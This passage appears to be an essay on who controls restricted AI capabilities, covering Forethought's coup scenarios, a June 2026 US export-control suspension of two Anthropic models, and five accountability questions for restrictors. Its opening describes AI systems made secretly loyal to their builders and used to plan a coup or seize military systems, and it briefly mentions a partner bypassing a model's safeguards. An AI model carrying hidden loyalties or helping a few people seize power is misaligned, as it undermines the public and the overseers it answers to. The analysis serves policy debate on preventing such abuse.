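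*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. Someone who builds or trains the systems could make them secretly loyal to himself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the report comparing such a system to a human spy and warning that a whole AI workforce could be copied from a few compromised systems. A few people could also gain power through exclusive access to the most capable AI, which could plan a coup or break into an army's computers for them.

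*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next model and gradually start using it for their own ends. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that people already in office might use an automated military to stay in power. These scenarios are hypothetical, and a coup would still meet resistance from other governments and millions of people. But they show how people who restrict access to a model could misuse it themselves.

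Forethought wants developers to check their models for hidden loyalties and to share powerful capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has sole access to them. Such sharing is a limited form of diffusion, and it works only if the parties are independent. If the army, the courts and the legislature all use the same company's model, a single hidden loyalty could compromise all three.

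### The June 2026 directive

The US government's suspension of Anthropic's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, is the best recent example of a restrictor using its power. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first time the US is known to have used export controls against a particular frontier AI model.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the order. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), his department's export-control arm, can use to tell one company privately that it needs a license. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comments that normally come before a new rule (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer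 Fane, a law firm that had an interest in the matter because it represented a customer suing over the order. The letter became public four days later, when Bloomberg published it.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. S&P Global (2026) reported that he contrasted this with ordinary license applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. When members asked who had analyzed the danger, he pointed to a testing center elsewhere in the Commerce Department. The Commerce Department had therefore both judged the danger and imposed the restriction, and it later decided when to lift it.

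The government and Anthropic disagreed about the facts. Rozenshtein recounts the government's version from David Sacks, a former White House official, who said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could yield a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports a senior official's view that the company's conduct had damaged the government's trust. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

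Everyone lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell its users' nationalities. Rozenshtein notes that barring the company's own foreign employees might have kept away some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and "certain trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5 on June 26, so American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure regained access first. The exemption didn't cover Fable 5, which stayed unavailable to everyone until July 1. Anthropic's older models remained available throughout, which limited the harm.

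People who lost access could do little about it. Anthropic obeyed, objected publicly and negotiated. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that the company dropped the case once access returned, so no court decided whether the order was lawful.

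The answer would have depended largely on whether using a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on this, because a user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights. Mayer Brown adds that BIS had told companies in three earlier opinions that remote use of software is not an export. The government could reply that rivals can train their own models on the answers, so access gives away part of the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this with a program that users can run but whose source code they can't read. Someone might reconstruct the code with a lot of work, but the export rules don't treat giving such a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein considers the government's legal authority plausible, particularly over the weights and perhaps over dangerous answers, but much less clear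 over all foreign use.

Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. It had also trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. So the order probably did some good, though a private request backed by better evidence might have achieved the same.

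Lutnick reserved the right to impose the controls again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane observes that his letter set no criteria for doing so and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. In republican terms, Anthropic got its models back but still depends on the department's goodwill. According to DW, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and OpenAI announced a limited release the day Lutnick made his exemptions. An executive order of June 2 had ruled out mandatory licensing for such models, but the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the directive amounted to mandatory licensing. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process, and a threat like this can make the process compulsory even if BIS never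 acts on it.

The government faced some checks. Members of both parties questioned Kessler in public, a lawsuit was under way within eleven days, and Americans can vote the administration out. The government can also restrict technology more openly. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a published rule on remote use of advanced AI chips. Companies can read that rule and compare it with how officials treat their competitors, which they couldn't do with a private letter to Anthropic.

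### Five questions for a restrictor

Anyone judging a restriction on a dangerous capability can ask the following questions about whoever imposes it.

1. Who authorizes it? Someone other than the person who wants the restriction should have to agree to it, preferably a court or an agency that gains nothing from it. In June, the Commerce Department needed nobody's consent.
2. Can the people it excludes contest it? They need to know the reasons, and they need to put their case to someone who can overrule the decision. A complaint form that the restrictor reads and ignores doesn't count.
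3. Do several independent bodies hold the capability? If only one does, nobody else can test its claims about the danger or resist it if it turns the capability on them.
4. What does the holder log? The record should cover how its own staff use the capability as well as whom it refuses, and outside inspectors should keep a copy that the holder can't alter.
5. When does the restriction expire? It should lapse on a fixed date unless the restrictor gives fresh evidence for renewing it. Lutnick's first letter lasted until he chose to withdraw it.

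A government may have good reason to act before a hearing, for instance if attackers are already using the model. It could restrict the model at once, provided that a court reviews the evidence within a week and the restriction lapses if the court isn't convinced. If some of the evidence has to stay secret, a judge can still review it. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write standards and a process into law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for something similar days before the order. He wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models on the basis of outside assessments, with protection against political favoritism.

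The same questions apply to companies. Anthropic chose Project Glasswing's partners itself, and a maintainer it left out had nobody to appeal to. A company's restriction is often easier to escape than a government's, because a rival may sell a similar model, but that is little help when only one company has the capability.

Having several independent holders conflicts with the case for keeping their number small. If each holder has a 2 percent chance per year of losing a copy to thieves, the chance that at least one of five will lose a copy in a given year is nearly 10 percent. For the most dangerous models, it would be safer to keep one well-guarded copy, let outside bodies test it there, and require several of them to consent to the most dangerous uses. This would protect the outside bodies less than having their own copies, because the host could lock them out. But a lockout would be visible,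 and a court could treat it as a breach.

The table compares three arrangements for a technology that lets a few people cause mass harm and is hard to defend against. It assumes that the restrictions work and that, under checked restriction, whoever restricts the technology meets all five conditions.

| Control that ordinary people have | Wide diffusion | Unchecked monopoly | Checked restriction |
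|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Weak, because attack costs less than defense | Strong against outsiders, none against the holder | Strong against outsiders, and the holder needs others' consent |
| Abortive | Weak, unless the harm spreads slowly | The holder can stop others, but nobody can stop the holder | Courts or other bodies can halt misuse |
| Responsive | Fails against attackers who hide or don't mind dying | The holder can punish others but answers to nobody | Logs help courts identify and punish abusers |

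Checked restriction works best for this kind of technology, but it depends on courts that officials obey and inspectors who understand the technology. Where a country lacks these, restriction may turn into the monopoly in the middle column, regardless of the law. For software flaws, diffusion works better than the table indicates, because one fix can protect everybody who installs it.

The checks also tend not to extend to other countries. A foreign customer, such as a Canadian hospital, can't vote in American elections and may find it hard to get a hearing in an American court. Some countries could bargain for better treatment, since restrictors depend on them too. The Netherlands, for example, is home to the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, so the United States has a reason to listen to its complaints. This is a modest form of Deudney's mutual restraint.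 A country that has nothing to withhold would need a treaty that gives it notice of restrictions, the reasons for them and a right of appeal.
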